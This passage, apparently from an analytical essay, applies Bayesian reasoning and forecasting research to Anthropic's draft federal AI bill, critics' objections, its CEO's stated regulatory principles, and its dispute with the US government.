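The two texts agree on the computing threshold, which supports Cimino's account that the draft translated the framework into legislative language. On blocking models, the draft took a cautious item from the June list of options and added conditions. This doesn't contradict the framework, though a reader of Anthropic's short public summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would have expected more from its promise of "government authority to block or deter dangerous deployments." The texts do conflict on state laws, because the framework supported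 overriding the states only if there was a rigorous federal regime, and the draft took away state powers without providing one.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that under the draft the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators, and that judges would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. He also says the draft has better provisions than FRONTIER on security and on models that escape containment, which a reader who saw only the backlash would have missed.

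What the draft reveals about Anthropic depends on why the company wrote it that way. Hashim thinks Anthropic was protecting itself after a capricious executive branch had targeted it. The Pentagon dispute makes that plausible, since a lab that an official has punished overnight has good reason to want a judge involved. Cimino said instead that some members of Congress would not pass a bill that left the states free. On his account, the draft shows more about what Anthropic thought the ratifiers would accept than about what it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that lawmakers take a circulated bill as a request, so Anthropic must have been fairly content with its terms. He is right that the draft is evidence of what the company would accept, though a draft with blank penalties is weaker evidence than a finished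 bill.

As an illustration, suppose an observer had given a 25% chance to the claim that Anthropic asks lawmakers for weaker rules than it supports in public. A company that does this might circulate such a draft 60% of the time, while a consistent company might do so 20% of the time, through haste or compromise. The draft is then three times as likely if the claim is true, so the estimate rises to 50%, which is a large change for one document but still leaves the question open.

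Anthropic replied within days. Cimino called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He was also willing to reconsider the threshold for harm, which came from California law. The quick reply suggests that Anthropic cared what its critics thought. But a company that had been lobbying for weak rules would also have promised a revision once the text was public, so the promise barely changes an observer's estimate of whether Anthropic was doing that, and the revised text will be better evidence.

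Amodei answered a critic at length in early December, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) carries his reply in Chinese. He accepted that the draft overrode too much state law and that Anthropic shouldn't have packaged it to look like a complete bill. He wrote that he had not read it because it wasn't a serious attempt to get a law passed. He also denied that Anthropic advocates different things in public and in private. His admission that he hadn't read the draft is somewhat credible because it is embarrassing for a chief executive who campaigns on the subject, but it also distances him from the text.

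Anthropic's CEO wrote that the company will support five measures: internal risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, waiting periods to slow AI systems that improve themselves, and the power to hold back unsafe models. Federal law would mainly set a minimum for the states. He had set out five principles in an essay on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that Democrats were about to take control of Congress at the time. A company that was only adapting to the change in power would have published much the same essay that week. A more useful prediction to check is that Anthropic will endorse a bill containing those measures, without privately asking for weaker terms, if one reaches a committee vote in 2027.

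### Four ways to go wrong

Anger is weak evidence of resolve. People who intend to hold out and people who intend to settle both lose their tempers, so the likelihood ratio for an insult is close to 1. Trump's post of 27 February insulted Anthropic's staff and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out, yet White House officials were talking to Amodei about Mythos seven weeks later.

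When a company profits from refusing a government contract, the refusal is weaker evidence that the company is sincere, but it isn't evidence that the company is insincere. Suppose a refusal wins so many customers that 95% of sincere companies would refuse, and 90% of insincere ones. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so an observer who thought the company 50% likely to be sincere should move to about 51%, not drop to 20%. The same reasoning applies to officials. Hegseth's stand may have pleased the president, which makes it weaker evidence of conviction but doesn't show that he had none.

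People also judge decisions by how they turned out. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that participants rated the same medical decision or gamble as better when they learned it had ended well. Anthropic's refusal might have looked reckless in September, when the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company, and shrewd in November, after its share sale, but neither event changes what Amodei expected to lose in February.

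Disputes that end in private distort an observer's starting estimate of how often companies hold out. Imagine 100 disputes, of which 80 end quietly, with the company giving in 60 times, and 20 become public, with the company holding out 12 times. An observer who sees only the public ones will conclude that companies hold out 60% of the time, when the figure for all 100 is 32%. The 60% figure is the right starting point for a dispute that is already public, but it is far too high as an estimate of how often AI companies hold out against government pressure in general. The quiet disputes needed to correct it leave few records.

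### How well people predict disputes

Unaided expert judgment has a poor record. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) collected many thousands of predictions from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. As a group they did little better than chance, and worse than simple statistical rules.

In *Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2007), Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong studied conflicts closer to a standoff between a lab and a government. They gave people descriptions of eight real conflicts, including labor disputes, and asked them to pick the outcome from a short list. Experts on conflict chose correctly about a third of the time, barely more often than novices or random guessing, but were still confident in their answers. In related experiments, Green found that game theorists also did little better than novices,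 while groups of students who acted out the parties' roles were right about 60% of the time. These results give little reason to expect a model of audience costs to predict how a particular dispute will end, and such models are more useful for identifying which facts to look for.

Forecasting can improve with practice. The US intelligence community's research agency ran a tournament from 2011 to 2015 in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events. Some were reliably better than others, and less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved accuracy. *Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov et al., 2020) found that the best forecasters tended to update often and by small amounts. The tournament's questions had clear answers within months, as the dated predictions in the procedure would, but a forecast of whether a chief executive was sincere can't be scored.

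No published record of scored forecasts on disputes between AI labs and governments seems to exist. Anyone could start one using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The illustrative 66% for the ban on 27 February would score about 0.44 if the reports about Mythos are right. The 83% for the company would score about 0.03 if Anthropic keeps both limits until the end of the year, and about 0.69 if it doesn't. Two scores would mostly reflect luck, but twenty would begin to show whether the ratios behind the forecasts were any good. Without such a record, an observer who reaches 93% by multiplying guesses should probably report something nearer 85%.
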